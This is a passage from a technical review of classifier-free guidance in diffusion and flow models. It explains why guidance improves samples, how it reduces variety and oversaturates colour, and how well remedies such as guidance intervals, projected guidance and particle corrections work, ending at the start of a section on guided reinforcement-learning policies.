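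The FID between two classes measures how similar their images look, with lower values meaning greater similarity. By this measure, classes generated without guidance (w = 1) were consistently closer together than the same classes in the training photographs, and guidance moved them apart. Unguided samples therefore lack some of what distinguishes one class from another. Guidance may improve samples by amplifying the features of the requested class, or by moving samples away from errors that the conditional and unconditional predictions share.

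### Amplifying class features

Li and colleagues studied the first possibility in a simplified model whose denoiser is a linear function of the noisy image. The best linear denoiser depends on the data only through the average image and the covariance, which records how pixels vary together. The principal components of the covariance are the directions in which images vary most, and they often reflect something generic, such as a dark foreground against a bright background. Along each component, the denoiser keeps a fraction λ / (λ + σ²) of the noisy image's deviation from the average, where λ is the variance of the data along that component and σ² is the variance of the noise.

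Different ImageNet classes have similar covariances, so the linear model turns the same noise into similar images whatever the label. Real networks behave much like this linear denoiser at high and moderate noise, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks partly share its weakness.

Let μ_c and μ_u be the average images of the class and of the whole dataset, and let K_c and K_u be the matrices that apply the kept fractions. With I for the identity matrix, the guided score becomes:

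guided = conditional + ((w − 1) / σ²) · [(K_c − K_u)(x − μ_c) + (I − K_u)(μ_c − μ_u)]

The part containing μ_c − μ_u is the mean shift. It applies the same push to every sample, in the direction that separates the class average from the overall average.

The part containing K_c − K_u depends on the sample. Suppose σ² is 1 and, along some direction, the variance is 4 within the class and 1 in the whole dataset. The conditional denoiser keeps 0.8 of the deviation and the unconditional one keeps 0.5, so guidance pushes the sample further from the class average. If the two variances are swapped, K_c − K_u is −0.3 and guidance shrinks the deviation. Guidance therefore amplifies features that vary more within the class than in the whole dataset, and suppresses those that vary less.

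When the two covariances share the same principal components, guidance over a whole run multiplies the standard deviation along each component by (λ_c / λ_u)^((w − 1) / 2). At w = 3, this doubles the standard deviation along a component where the conditional variance is twice the dataset's, and halves it where the conditional variance is half the dataset's. This matches the one-dimensional examples above, where the output variances were 8 and 0.125.

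Li and colleagues switched on one part of guidance at a time for the class "tench", a fish that ImageNet photographs typically show in someone's hands. The boost made this pattern visible, and the suppression reduced background clutter. The mean shift strengthened the features of the average tench picture but made the samples more alike.

They then turned to the real network, keeping EDM's conditional prediction at high and moderate noise but replacing its guidance with parts of the linear version. The mean shift alone gave nearly the same images as full guidance. They scored the images with FD-DINOv2, which uses the FID formula but takes its features from DINOv2, a newer image network. The mean shift improved this score up to a certain weight, after which the loss of variety made it worse. Even adding the shift once to the starting noise, with no guidance afterwards, improved quality. The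 other two parts had smaller effects, but they preserved each image's layout and worked over a wider range of weights. Their benefit depended on the class. For example, suppressing generic features helped with golden retrievers but did almost nothing for sports cars.

At low noise, the linear version no longer matches real guidance. Li and colleagues therefore estimated new directions for each image from the network's derivatives. When they amplified only the directions in which the conditional prediction exceeded the unconditional one, details sharpened much as they do under guidance. Amplifying all the main conditional directions often oversaturated the colours.

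A similar split appears in image generators that produce a picture token by token. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues found that the conditional and unconditional logits both mainly favour repeating the previous token, while the difference between them contains most of the texture.

The linear analysis shows which features guidance amplifies, but not why the result looks better. The same three parts would appear even if both scores were exact, and they would then only distort the data. To explain the improvement, we also need to know what is wrong with the conditional prediction.

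### Moving away from shared errors

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) traces the fault to training. The training loss heavily penalises a model that gives too little probability to any part of the data. A network with limited capacity therefore spreads its probability too widely, and some samples land in regions it has learned badly. On a two-dimensional dataset shaped like a branching tree, a small unguided network placed many points outside the branches. In an image model, such points would be broken or unrealistic pictures.

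The unconditional prediction is usually worse than the conditional one, because it has to cover every class and gets only a small share of the training. EDM2-S, a small model from the successor family to EDM, has an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them. Since the conditional distribution fits the data more tightly, the ratio of conditional to unconditional density rises towards the real data, and guidance pushes stray samples back. In the toy dataset, a weight of 4 removed the stray points but also left whole branches without samples.

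To separate the two effects, Karras and colleagues invented autoguidance. It uses the same formula but replaces the unconditional prediction with that of a smaller, less-trained network, which receives the same label as the main one. If guidance worked only by emphasising the label, this substitution should remove the benefit. On ImageNet at 512×512 pixels, it increased the benefit:

| Model | Guidance | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
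|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | none | 2.56 | 68.64 |
| EDM2-S | classifier-free | 2.23 (w = 1.4) | 52.32 (w = 1.9) |
| EDM2-S | autoguidance | 1.34 (w = 2.1) | 36.67 (w = 2.45) |
| EDM2-XXL | none | 1.91 | 42.84 |
| EDM2-XXL | classifier-free | 1.81 (w = 1.2) | 33.09 (w = 1.7) |
| EDM2-XXL | autoguidance | 1.25 (w = 2.05) | 24.18 (w = 2.3) |
| EDM2-S, no labels | none | 11.67 | 209.53 |
| EDM2-S, no labels | autoguidance | 3.86 (w = 2.85) | 90.39 (w = 2.9) |

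These figures are best cases, because Karras and colleagues searched for the best weight and model-averaging length separately for each measure. For EDM2-S, the guiding network was one size smaller and received a sixteenth of the training, so it added only 3.6% to the training compute. Reducing only its training gave an FID of 1.51, and reducing only its size gave 2.13, so most of the gain came from the shorter training. The model without labels has no condition to amplify, but its FID still fell by two thirds.

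Karras and colleagues think a weaker version of a model makes similar but larger errors in the same places. Suppose the correct value for a pixel is 1.0, the main model predicts 1.1 and the weaker one predicts 1.2. At w = 2, the guided value is 1.2 + 2 × (1.1 − 1.2) = 1.0, and the error cancels.

"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" found that the guiding network has to be worse in the same way as the main one. The paper tested this by deliberately damaging EDM2-S. Randomly switching off 5% of its units raised FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and switching off 10% raised it to 15.00. Guiding the 5% version with the 10% version brought FID back to 2.55, at a weight of 2.25. Adding 10% and 20% more noise to the input gave FIDs of 3.96 and 9.73, and guiding the first version with the second brought FID back to 2.56, at a weight of 2. But when one network had missing units and the other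 had extra noise, no weight above 1 helped.

### Better samples from less accurate predictions

Simple error cancellation does not explain the weights that people use. If guidance cancelled errors at every step, it would make predictions more accurate. *Guidance as Variance Matching* tested this by adding noise to real images and comparing the models' predictions with the originals. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, the published weight of 4.5 increased the squared error at every step, by up to four times. For most of the models tested, a weight of 1 or less gave the lowest error. Because the test started from real images, guidance could still correct the flawed samples that arise during generation.

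The gap in quality between the two predictions still matters. Another experiment in the paper used EDM2-XS, an even smaller ImageNet model, and applied a weight of 2 in one range of noise levels at a time. At high noise, the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions was fifteen times the model's error and consisted almost entirely of label information. Guidance there made FID worse. At lower noise, the difference was smaller than the model's error, and up to 42% of it changed when training was repeated with a different random seed. Guidance here improved FID by 4–10%.

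This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that the mean shift improved images at high noise. The two experiments used different models, and Li and colleagues scored each class separately with FD-DINOv2. Early guidance probably makes the class clearer but reduces variety, so its net effect would depend on the weight and the measure.

*Guidance as Variance Matching* offers another explanation, that guidance restores lost variance. A denoiser's predictions vary less than real images because they are averages over possible clean images. Setting the weight so that the variance of the guided predictions equals that of the data gives 4.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with published weights of 4.5 and 7.5.

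Extrapolating in the opposite direction, away from the stronger model, can also match the variance. To test this, the researchers paired Stable Diffusion 1.5 with CommonCanvas, a similar model trained on different images. Guiding either model away from the other improved both FID and FD-DINOv2, which is hard to explain if guidance only moves away from the model with larger errors. Not every pair behaved this way, and the theory also leaves out the information in the condition itself.

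In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2026) saw guidance on one-dimensional data push samples away from the boundaries between classes, where the classes overlap and are hard to learn. To check the idea on images, they trained a second model to move generated samples towards their nearest real neighbours, and quality improved. This is weak support for the idea, because such a correction should help wherever the bad samples lie.

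Much of the gain in image quality comes from contrasting a better prediction with a worse one. Autoguidance provides the clearest evidence, because it improves images even though both predictions use the same condition. The condition still matters, since a user who types a prompt also wants the image to match it, and ImageNet scores barely measure that.

### What gets worse as the weight rises

No single weight is best by every measure. *Guidance as Variance Matching* reports the following scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Precision is computed from DINOv2 features, and the CLIP score uses a separate model to measure how well an image matches its caption.

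| w | FID (lower is better) | FD-DINOv2 (lower is better) | Precision | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 13.40 | 251.4 | 0.665 | 0.2613 |
| 2.4 | 15.60 | 227.1 | 0.722 | 0.2680 |
| 4.14 | 20.15 | 240.0 | 0.748 | 0.2713 |
| 11.5 | 23.26 | 280.5 | 0.722 | 0.2740 |

Caption matching keeps improving up to a weight of 11.5, while FID is already worse at 2.4 than at 1.6. People preferred the higher weights in an informal blind comparison with 1,458 votes from 41 people, where images at w = 4.14 had an Elo rating of 1048, against 985 at 2.4 and 874 at 1.6. The 174-point gap implies that an image at 4.14 would beat one at 1.6 about 73% of the time. Voters saw two images at a time, so they could judge quality but not variety across a large set. The comparison also included no constant weight above 4.14, so it does not show at what point people would stop preferring more guidance.

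Raising the weight reduces variety, so different starting noises lead to similar images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, recall based on Inception features was highest with no guidance. In Karras and colleagues' grids of tree frogs, minibuses and mushrooms at w = 4, classifier-free guidance steered each class towards a few standard compositions, while autoguidance kept much more variety. *Guidance as Variance Matching* suggests that a fixed pair of networks makes similar errors on similar inputs, so amplifying those errors pushes neighbouring samples the same way. In a toy dataset with ten clusters, giving neighbouring samples similar random pushes was enough to concentrate them in fewer clusters.

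Guidance makes the features that distinguish the requested subject stronger than they are in ordinary examples. This is the visible effect of the outward shift that Pfrommer and colleagues measured. Karras and colleagues show an unusual picture of a palace that becomes an idealised one as w rises from 1 to 3. With the prompt "A blue jay standing on a large basket of rainbow macarons", guidance made the image much better but simplified its style and layout.

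**Oversaturated colour.** Colours become more intense than in real photographs, and in extreme cases pixel values reach the limit of their range. Kang and Zwicker (2026) measured this in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, using Mochi, an open text-to-video model. On a scale from 0 for grey to 1 for pure colour, average saturation rose from 0.35 at w = 3.2 to 0.40 at 4.5 and 0.47 at 9, then levelled off. A separate colourfulness index rose from 45 to 75 between w = 3.2 and w = 12.7.

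### When a larger weight repairs a failed video

Users often accept these defects because they want the model to follow the prompt. Kang and Zwicker tested how well this works when a text-to-video model leaves out part of a request. They looked at three kinds of failure:

- **Rare compositions** combine things that seldom occur together, such as a beach and snow. The model shows an ordinary beach.
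- **Negations** exclude something, as in a highway with no vehicles. The vehicles appear anyway.
- **Temporal prompts** require an event late in the clip, such as a wave that flattens a sandcastle. The wave never arrives.

For each kind of failure, they used 400 existing prompts designed to provoke it, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use. They generated one clip per prompt on Mochi, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, and used a multimodal AI model to judge whether each clip had failed. On Mochi, they then raised the weight from its default of 4.5 to 9.

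Some failed prompts succeed on a second attempt by luck, so Kang and Zwicker also measured how often changing only the random seed fixed the failure. They tested this on a subset of 160 prompts of each kind.

| Mochi | Failures at w = 4.5 | Failures at w = 9 | Failures repaired by w = 9 | Failures repaired by a new seed | Successes broken by w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare composition | 47.2% | 29.7% | 54.0% | 32.5% | 15.2% |
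| Negation | 36.5% | 40.7% | 17.1% | 25.0% | 16.5% |
| Temporal | 49.5% | 52.7% | 32.8% | 27.9% | 38.6% |

The higher weight helped only with rare compositions. For negations, it fixed fewer failures than trying again did. For temporal prompts, it broke about as many clips as it fixed.

The size of the benefit is less certain than it appears in the table, because the clips at the two weights started from different noise. In a repeat on the 160-prompt subset with matching noise, the higher weight fixed 60 rare-composition clips and broke 31, out of 480 pairs. This lowered the failure rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 17.5 in the main experiment. One of the three repeats showed no benefit. Weights of 6.4 and 12.7 also helped with rare compositions, but no weight tested had a clear effect on the other two kinds.

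Kang and Zwicker argue that a failed clip is usually a good video of an easier prompt, such as the sandcastle scene without the wave. They tested this by generating eight clips of each kind from shortened prompts. The judge found the expected default scene in all eight temporal cases and six of the eight rare compositions. The test was uninformative for negations because a highway can be empty by chance.

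The shortened prompt also allows a measurement during sampling. Kang and Zwicker call it demand:

demand = ‖full prompt − shortened prompt‖ / ‖full prompt − blank‖

Each term is the network's prediction on the same noisy video, and the result is averaged over the first quarter of the sampling steps. A value near 0 means that adding the difficult part hardly changes the prediction. Calculating the value takes about a quarter of the compute needed to generate one video.

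On all three models, failed prompts had lower demand than successful ones for rare compositions and temporal prompts, but higher demand for negations. The correlations were small (0.04 to 0.35 in magnitude), but their signs were consistent. Kang and Zwicker conclude that rare compositions fail because the difficult part of the prompt has too little influence, which a larger weight can strengthen. For negations, they suggest that the word "vehicles" has a strong influence in the wrong direction. Temporal prompts also fail for lack of influence, but one weight applies to every frame and cannot make an event happen late.

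Demand also helped predict which rare compositions a larger weight would repair. The larger weight repaired about one in four failures in the quarter with the lowest demand, no more than a new seed would, and about two in three in the quarter with the highest. Kang and Zwicker estimated the dividing line at a demand of 0.59, with a wide 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.14. The larger weight repaired 64.9% of failures above the line and 38.5% below it.

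They also tested three published corrections on Mochi, each designed for one kind of failure. All three change the guidance step, and all reduced failures on rare compositions, as one would expect if any strengthening helps there. Only NEGATE, which steers away from the forbidden content, lowered the failure rate on negations, repairing 50.0% of failures. Only TPD, which treats early and late frames differently, lowered the rate on temporal prompts, repairing 50.5%. Kang co-wrote all three corrections and their prompt sets, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The judging is also imprecise. A second judge, asked the same question about every clip, agreed with the original verdict on 75% of a sample of 201.

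These results suggest that a larger weight helps only where the difference between the two predictions already points the right way. The formula supports part of this, because raising w at any one step lengthens the difference without changing its direction. The experiments do not establish the rest, because demand measures only size. If the difference pointed towards the vehicles, a larger weight should produce more of them, but negation failures on Mochi did not increase steadily with the weight.

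The CogVideoX results are a stronger reason for caution. When Kang and Zwicker raised the model's guidance weight from 7 to 12, negation failures fell from 38.8% to 25.5%, although failed negations had high demand on this model too. Rare-composition failures rose from 51.8% to 71.8%. Of the 103 rare-composition clips that succeeded at the lower weight but failed at the higher one, 33 collapsed into blank frames or abstract textures, and the other 70 were coherent but mostly showed the common version of the scene. A larger weight can therefore improve results for one kind of prompt on one model and worsen them on another, and Kang and Zwicker recommend testing each model at the higher weight before relying on it.

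## Which changes to the guidance step reduce the damage?

Ordinary guidance applies the same weight at every noise level and does not limit how far it can move the prediction. The remedies below change only the sampler, not the trained network. Some change when guidance is applied, some restrict the size or direction of its adjustment, and others try to correct the distribution that the sampler draws from.

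### Guidance only at middle noise levels

The simplest remedy switches guidance off for part of the run. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, replaced the constant weight with:

w(σ) = w if σ_lo < σ ≤ σ_hi, and 1 otherwise

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise left in the sample. Outside the interval, the sampler needs only the conditional prediction, so it skips the second network evaluation and runs faster.

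The idea came from a one-dimensional example with exact scores and two modes in the conditional data. At w = 6, guidance at high noise pushes samples away from the unconditional data and far outside the region where noisy data normally lie. The samples return as the noise falls, but almost all end up in the same mode. Turning guidance off at high noise restores both modes, while turning it off at low noise changes little.

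The bell curves from the earlier sections show the size of the effect. With unconditional data from N(0, 1), conditional data from N(1, 0.5) and w = 3, constant guidance produces N(2, 0.125). Suppose that guidance starts only when the noise variance has fallen to 1. The samples then follow N(1, 1.5), while the centre of the guided paths is at 2.5. During the rest of the run, this centre moves to 2 and deviations from it shrink by a factor of 0.385:

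mean = 2 − 1.5 × 0.385 = 1.42

variance = 1.5 × 0.385² = 0.22

The tilted distribution is N(1.5, 0.25), so starting guidance late removes the overshoot and most of the excess shrinkage. Switching guidance off again at a noise variance of 0.1 gives N(1.37, 0.26), which is only slightly different.

On ImageNet at 512×512 pixels, the interval improved every model that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested. The best weight for each score is in brackets.

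| Model | FID, whole run | FID, interval | FD-DINOv2, whole run | FD-DINOv2, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 (1.4) | 1.68 (2.1) | 52.32 (1.9) | 46.25 (3.2) |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 (1.2) | 1.40 (2.0) | 33.09 (1.7) | 29.16 (2.9) |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 (1.5) | 2.40 (2.5) | 51.97 (2.0) | 43.94 (4.0) |

EDM2-XXL reached its best FID with guidance at only 6 of 32 steps. These are again best cases, from a full search over the weight and both ends of the interval, and the best interval differed between the two measures. Autoguidance gave even lower FIDs on both EDM2 models, but it requires a second, weaker network.

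For Stable Diffusion XL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the settings by eye and reported no quality scores. They applied guidance in only half of the steps, at w = 16, which made sampling over 20% faster. Starting guidance too early simplified the layout and oversaturated the colours, while starting it too late produced cluttered pictures.

### Schedules that rise and fall

An interval has abrupt edges. Jin and colleagues, whose theory blames early guidance for lost compositions and late guidance for lost detail, instead used a weight that rises smoothly, peaks in the middle and falls again. They compared it with a constant weight and an interval on text prompts, using FID and ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. At w = 9 and a budget of 20 network evaluations, the results were:

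| Schedule | ImageReward (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.820 | 29.06 | 0.476 |
| Interval | 0.863 | 25.39 | 0.233 |
| Smooth | 1.049 | 28.46 | 0.332 |

The best schedule depends on the measure, which may be why Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who used FID and FD-DINOv2, found smooth weightings no better than a plain interval. Comparing methods at a weight of 9 also makes the alternatives to constant guidance look better than they should. With 10 evaluations and the best weight for each method, ImageReward was 0.894 for constant guidance and 0.950 for the smooth schedule.

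Jiang and Ma derived a schedule from their formula for the deterministic sampler's output. In that formula, the disagreement between the two scores counts in proportion to β, the rate at which the forward process adds noise. With the usual settings, β is about 200 times larger at the noisy end than at the clean end, so early steps dominate when the weight is constant. Their schedule is:

w(t) = 1 + C · (w̄ − 1) · (1 − a) · √a / β

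As before, a falls from nearly 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. Dividing by β evens out the steps. The factor √a weakens guidance while the sample is still mostly noise, and 1 − a weakens it near the end of sampling, when errors in the learned score grow. The constant C keeps the average weight at w̄.

A toy test with exact scores isolates the effect of timing. The data were ten points on a circle, and the condition made four of them twice as likely as the others. At w̄ = 9 with constant guidance, the least frequent of these four points appeared only 10% as often as the most frequent. A version of the schedule without the 1 − a factor, which is unnecessary with exact scores, raised that ratio to 81%.

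The gains on real models were smaller. On Stable Diffusion XL with 8 sampling steps and an average weight of 23, the schedule raised ImageReward from −0.72 to 0.40. But constant guidance reached 0.21 at a weight of 7, and the schedule's best was 0.42, at an average weight of 19. The lowest FIDs were almost equal, 72.9 for constant guidance and 73.5 for the schedule.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at an average weight of 23, increasing the number of sampling steps from 8 to 32 also cut the schedule's ImageReward lead over constant guidance from 0.36 to 0.05. A large part of the damage in the short runs therefore came from steps that were too coarse. More of the colour benefit remained at 32 steps, where saturation was 0.45 with constant guidance and 0.36 with the schedule, compared with 0.33 in real photographs.

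Jiang and Ma's interval baseline did badly, but they raised the guidance weight inside the interval to keep the average weight equal. For an average of 23, the weight inside the interval was almost 38. The result is therefore weak evidence against the interval as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed it.

### Clipping and rescaling

A second group of remedies changes the guided prediction itself. Google's Imagen used dynamic thresholding. At each step, this method takes the clean image implied by the current prediction, finds a chosen percentile of its pixel values, and clips the values beyond it. The textbook *Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends it for oversaturation and washed-out textures. It adds almost no computation, but it relies on pixels having a known range, and many current generators work on a compressed representation that has no such range. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) also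 say in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* that clipped images tend to lack detail.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, proposed a rule that works on either kind of model. They had changed Stable Diffusion's noise schedule so that training ended in pure noise, and found that guidance then overexposed the images. Their remedy returns the guided prediction to the standard deviation of the conditional one:

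rescaled = guided · std(conditional) / std(guided)

final = φ · rescaled + (1 − φ) · guided

When a prediction's values average zero, its standard deviation is proportional to its length as a vector, so two numbers are enough to show what the rule does. Let the unconditional prediction be (2, 0), the conditional prediction (3, 4) and w = 3:

guided = (2, 0) + 3 × (1, 4) = (5, 12)

The conditional prediction has length 5 and the guided one has length 13. Full rescaling multiplies the guided prediction by 5/13, which gives about (1.92, 4.62), with length 5. The second number is still 2.4 times the first, so the direction has not changed. With φ = 0.7, the result is (2.85, 6.83), which has the same direction and a length of 7.4.

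Rescaling can control brightness and contrast, but it cannot correct the direction of the guided prediction when that is wrong. Full rescaling made images look "overly plain", so Lin and colleagues chose φ = 0.7 at w = 7.5. Their complete set of changes improved the FID of a retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 22.96 to 21.66. They published no separate score for rescaling, so its share of that gain is unknown.

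*Diffusion Models* gives another version, which rescales the difference to the length of the unconditional prediction. This shortens a large difference but lengthens a small one, so it can strengthen guidance where the two predictions nearly agree.

### Removing the part that saturates colours

Sadat and colleagues split the difference between the two predictions into a part parallel to the conditional prediction and a part at right angles to it. They call their method adaptive projected guidance (APG). Its main rule is:

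guided = conditional + (w − 1) · (orthogonal part + η · parallel part)

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary guidance, and setting η = 0 removes the parallel part. In the two-number example, the difference (1, 4) splits into a parallel part of 0.76 × (3, 4) = (2.28, 3.04) and an orthogonal part of (−1.28, 0.96). At w = 3, the parallel part multiplies the conditional prediction by 1 + 2 × 0.76 = 2.52. In a picture, this pushes every value towards the end of its range, much as raising the contrast does. Without the parallel part, the guided prediction is (0.44, 5.92), with a length of 5.9. Unlike rescaling, projection changes the guided prediction's direction as well as its length.

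The projection has to use clean-image predictions. When Sadat and colleagues applied it to predicted noise instead, the images looked almost the same as with ordinary guidance. A sampler can easily convert one prediction into the other.

APG also caps the length of the difference at a chosen limit r. It uses reverse momentum too, which subtracts a fraction of the pushes from earlier steps so that pushes in the same direction do not keep building up. The whole correction takes about 0.45 milliseconds per step on Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 130 milliseconds for one run of the network.

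| Model | w | FID, ordinary | FID, APG | Recall, ordinary | Recall, APG | Saturation, ordinary | Saturation, APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.42 | 6.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.14 | 9.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.53 | 22.21 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.29 | 25.35 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

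In tests on EDM2-S, removing the projection raised saturation from 0.33 to 0.37, while removing the cap raised FID from 6.49 to 7.93. The cap accounts for more of the improvement in FID than the projection does.

The table shows how much damage APG prevents at high weights, where ordinary guidance does badly, but not how much it improves results at a well-chosen weight. Jin and colleagues' test at w = 9 with 20 evaluations also showed almost no colour benefit, with saturation at 0.476 for ordinary guidance and 0.472 for APG. The small number of evaluations or APG's settings may explain the discrepancy.

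The same projection helps autoguidance, which also oversaturates at high weights. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that the parallel part made up 50–60% of the length of the difference between the strong and weak models' predictions. Projection raised the highest usable weight from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3.

### A push that depends on the disagreement

Pavasovic and colleagues made guidance nonlinear to reduce the overshoot and shrinkage that their theory predicts in low dimensions. Writing Δ for the conditional score minus the unconditional score, their power-law rule is:

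guided = conditional + (w − 1) · ‖Δ‖^α · Δ

With α = 0, this is ordinary guidance. With the paper's usual setting of α = 0.9, the extra factor is 0.54 when Δ has length 0.5 and 1.87 when it has length 2. Guidance is therefore weaker for small disagreements, which may be unreliable, and stronger for large ones. Because ‖Δ‖ depends on the size of the image and the units of the score, users have to choose w again for each model.

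In a simulation with two classes in five dimensions, the rule raised the spread of samples within the requested class from 0.85 to 0.91 at w = 2.5, and from 0.83 to 0.92 at w = 21. The correct value is 1. In real models, the disagreement was small at the start and end of sampling and largest in between. The power law therefore concentrates guidance in the middle of the run, as an interval does, but the timing adapts to each sample.

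### Sampling the tilted distribution properly

The remedies so far reduce particular symptoms. Another approach is to make the sampler draw from the tilted distribution that the usual account promises. Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, identified what the guided score lacks:

tilted score = guided score + (w − 1) · ∇R

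R is a Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Here it compares the distributions of clean images that could have produced the noisy sample, with and without the condition. The missing term pushes samples towards places where these distributions differ more, which counteracts crowding. In the earlier bell-curve example, the guided score was 0.5 instead of 0, so the missing term is −0.5.

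Computing this term for a real image is impractical, but it vanishes as the noise goes to zero. Moufad and colleagues therefore use strong guidance only at low noise:

1. Generate a complete image with little or no guidance.
2. Add a moderate amount of noise to it.
3. Remove the noise with strong guidance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The first step preserves variety and the later rounds sharpen the result. Similar procedures that alternate between drawing a noisy version and drawing a clean one are called Gibbs sampling. For the bell curves at w = 3, rounds with a noise variance of 0.1 eventually settle at N(1.53, 0.23), close to the tilted distribution N(1.5, 0.25), while rounds with a noise variance of 1 settle at N(1.69, 0.17). Less noise gives a more accurate result but takes more rounds. With a noise variance of 0.1, the mean starts at the conditional mean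 of 1 and reaches only 1.16 after two rounds and 1.44 after ten.

The method divides a fixed budget of evaluations between the first image and the rounds, so it need not use more evaluations than ordinary guidance. Moufad and colleagues report large improvements over ordinary guidance on ImageNet and in text-to-audio generation, and results competitive with the best recent alternative.

Particle methods take a different route. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, run a batch of guided samples, called particles, side by side with a stochastic sampler. Each particle carries a log-weight that grows at the rate:

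½ · w(w − 1) · g(t)² · ‖conditional score − unconditional score‖²

This is the same quantity that lowers probabilities in Jiang and Ma's formula, with the sign reversed. The sampler then redraws the batch, picking each particle with probability proportional to the exponential of its log-weight, so a particle with a log-weight higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked on each draw. With exact scores and enough particles, the batch follows the tilted distribution.

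The log-weights use predictions the sampler has already computed, so the extra computation comes from running several particles. Redrawing can copy one particle many times. Copies made early drift apart as the sampler adds fresh noise, but copies made near the end stay almost identical. Skreta and colleagues report that the correction improves guided text-to-image generation.

Even a perfect sampler for the tilted distribution would lose variety, because that distribution is often narrower than the conditional one, as in the bell-curve example.

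### The remedies side by side

Published scores for different remedies are rarely comparable, since FID changes with the model, the dataset and the number of images. Pavasovic and colleagues compared remedies most broadly on shared models. They also tested CADS, which adds noise to the numerical representation of the condition to make outputs more varied. In the table, EDM2-S and DiT-XL/2 are ImageNet models, and the other two are text-to-image models that they trained themselves. Each cell gives FID, then recall.

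| Method | EDM2-S | DiT-XL/2 | Text-to-image, diffusion | Text-to-image, flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 2.29 / 0.582 | 2.27 / 0.584 | 8.58 / 0.569 | 5.20 / 0.594 |
| Interval | 1.87 / 0.598 | 1.97 / 0.632 | 8.58 / 0.553 | 5.00 / 0.602 |
| APG | 2.13 / 0.640 | 2.11 / 0.628 | 8.49 / 0.571 | 5.23 / 0.631 |
| CADS | 1.60 / 0.619 | 1.70 / 0.627 | 8.32 / 0.559 | 4.91 / 0.613 |
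| Power law | 1.93 / 0.631 | 2.05 / 0.595 | 8.11 / 0.553 | 4.81 / 0.619 |
| Power law with CADS | 1.52 / 0.622 | 1.63 / 0.639 | 7.98 / 0.573 | 4.71 / 0.624 |

The gains are smaller on the text-to-image models. The interval cut FID by 18% on EDM2-S, by 4% on the flow-matching model, and not at all on the other text-to-image model. APG's improvement on EDM2-S was also far smaller than in its original test at w = 4. Combining remedies worked best. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) likewise found that its method, which treats coarse and fine image patterns separately, improved when combined with either CADS or APG's projection.

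The comparison somewhat favours the power law, because its inventors ran every method. They got an FID of 1.87 for the guidance interval on EDM2-S, worse than the 1.68 that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues obtained, which suggests that more tuning could change the ranking.

None of these remedies removes the trade-off between quality and variety. The interval improved recall (variety) on ImageNet with little loss of precision (quality), but users still have to choose a weight. When the average weight in Jiang and Ma's schedule rose from 3 to 19 on Stable Diffusion XL, ImageReward rose from −0.53 to 0.42, but a diversity score for images from the same prompt fell from 5.79 to 4.62.

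Most of the text-to-image measurements come from Stable Diffusion models released in 2022 and 2023. Sadat and colleagues also tried APG on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where it corrected misspelt words in example images, but they gave no scores for this. There is even less evidence for video. Kang and Zwicker tested corrections on Mochi that were designed for particular kinds of failed prompt, but they did not test intervals, projection or the power law there.

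## How can guidance make a policy better than the behaviour it was trained on?

A policy can also be a diffusion or flow-matching model. At each decision, it receives a description of the situation, such as camera images and joint angles, and turns random noise into an action instead of a picture. Such policies usually come from imitation learning, which trains a network to reproduce recorded actions, so it copies mistakes along with skill. Offline reinforcement learning also learns from fixed recordings, without any new trials, but uses the rewards in them to look for a policy that earns more than the recorded behaviour did.

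Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, showed that ordinary guidance can do part of the work of improving a policy beyond the behaviour it was trained on. Their method, CFGRL, trains the policy much as imitation learning does, then uses guidance to improve it at sampling time.

In 2019, Kumar, Peng and Levine trained reward-conditioned policies, which learned to predict each recorded action from the situation and the reward that followed. To get good performance, users then requested a high reward. The Decision Transformer applied the idea to sequences of actions in 2021. Such policies correspond to guidance with w = 1 and, like plain conditional image models, can respond too weakly to the condition. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, trained one on 20 simulated manipulation tasks and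 found that the requested value had little effect on its actions. Switching from a low request to a high one changed the actions less than half as much as switching the starting noise did.

### Labelling actions and guiding towards "good"

CFGRL judges an action by its advantage, which compares it with what the reference policy would do on average. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward after taking action a in situation s and then following the reference policy. Let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions that the reference policy would take in s. Then:

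A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

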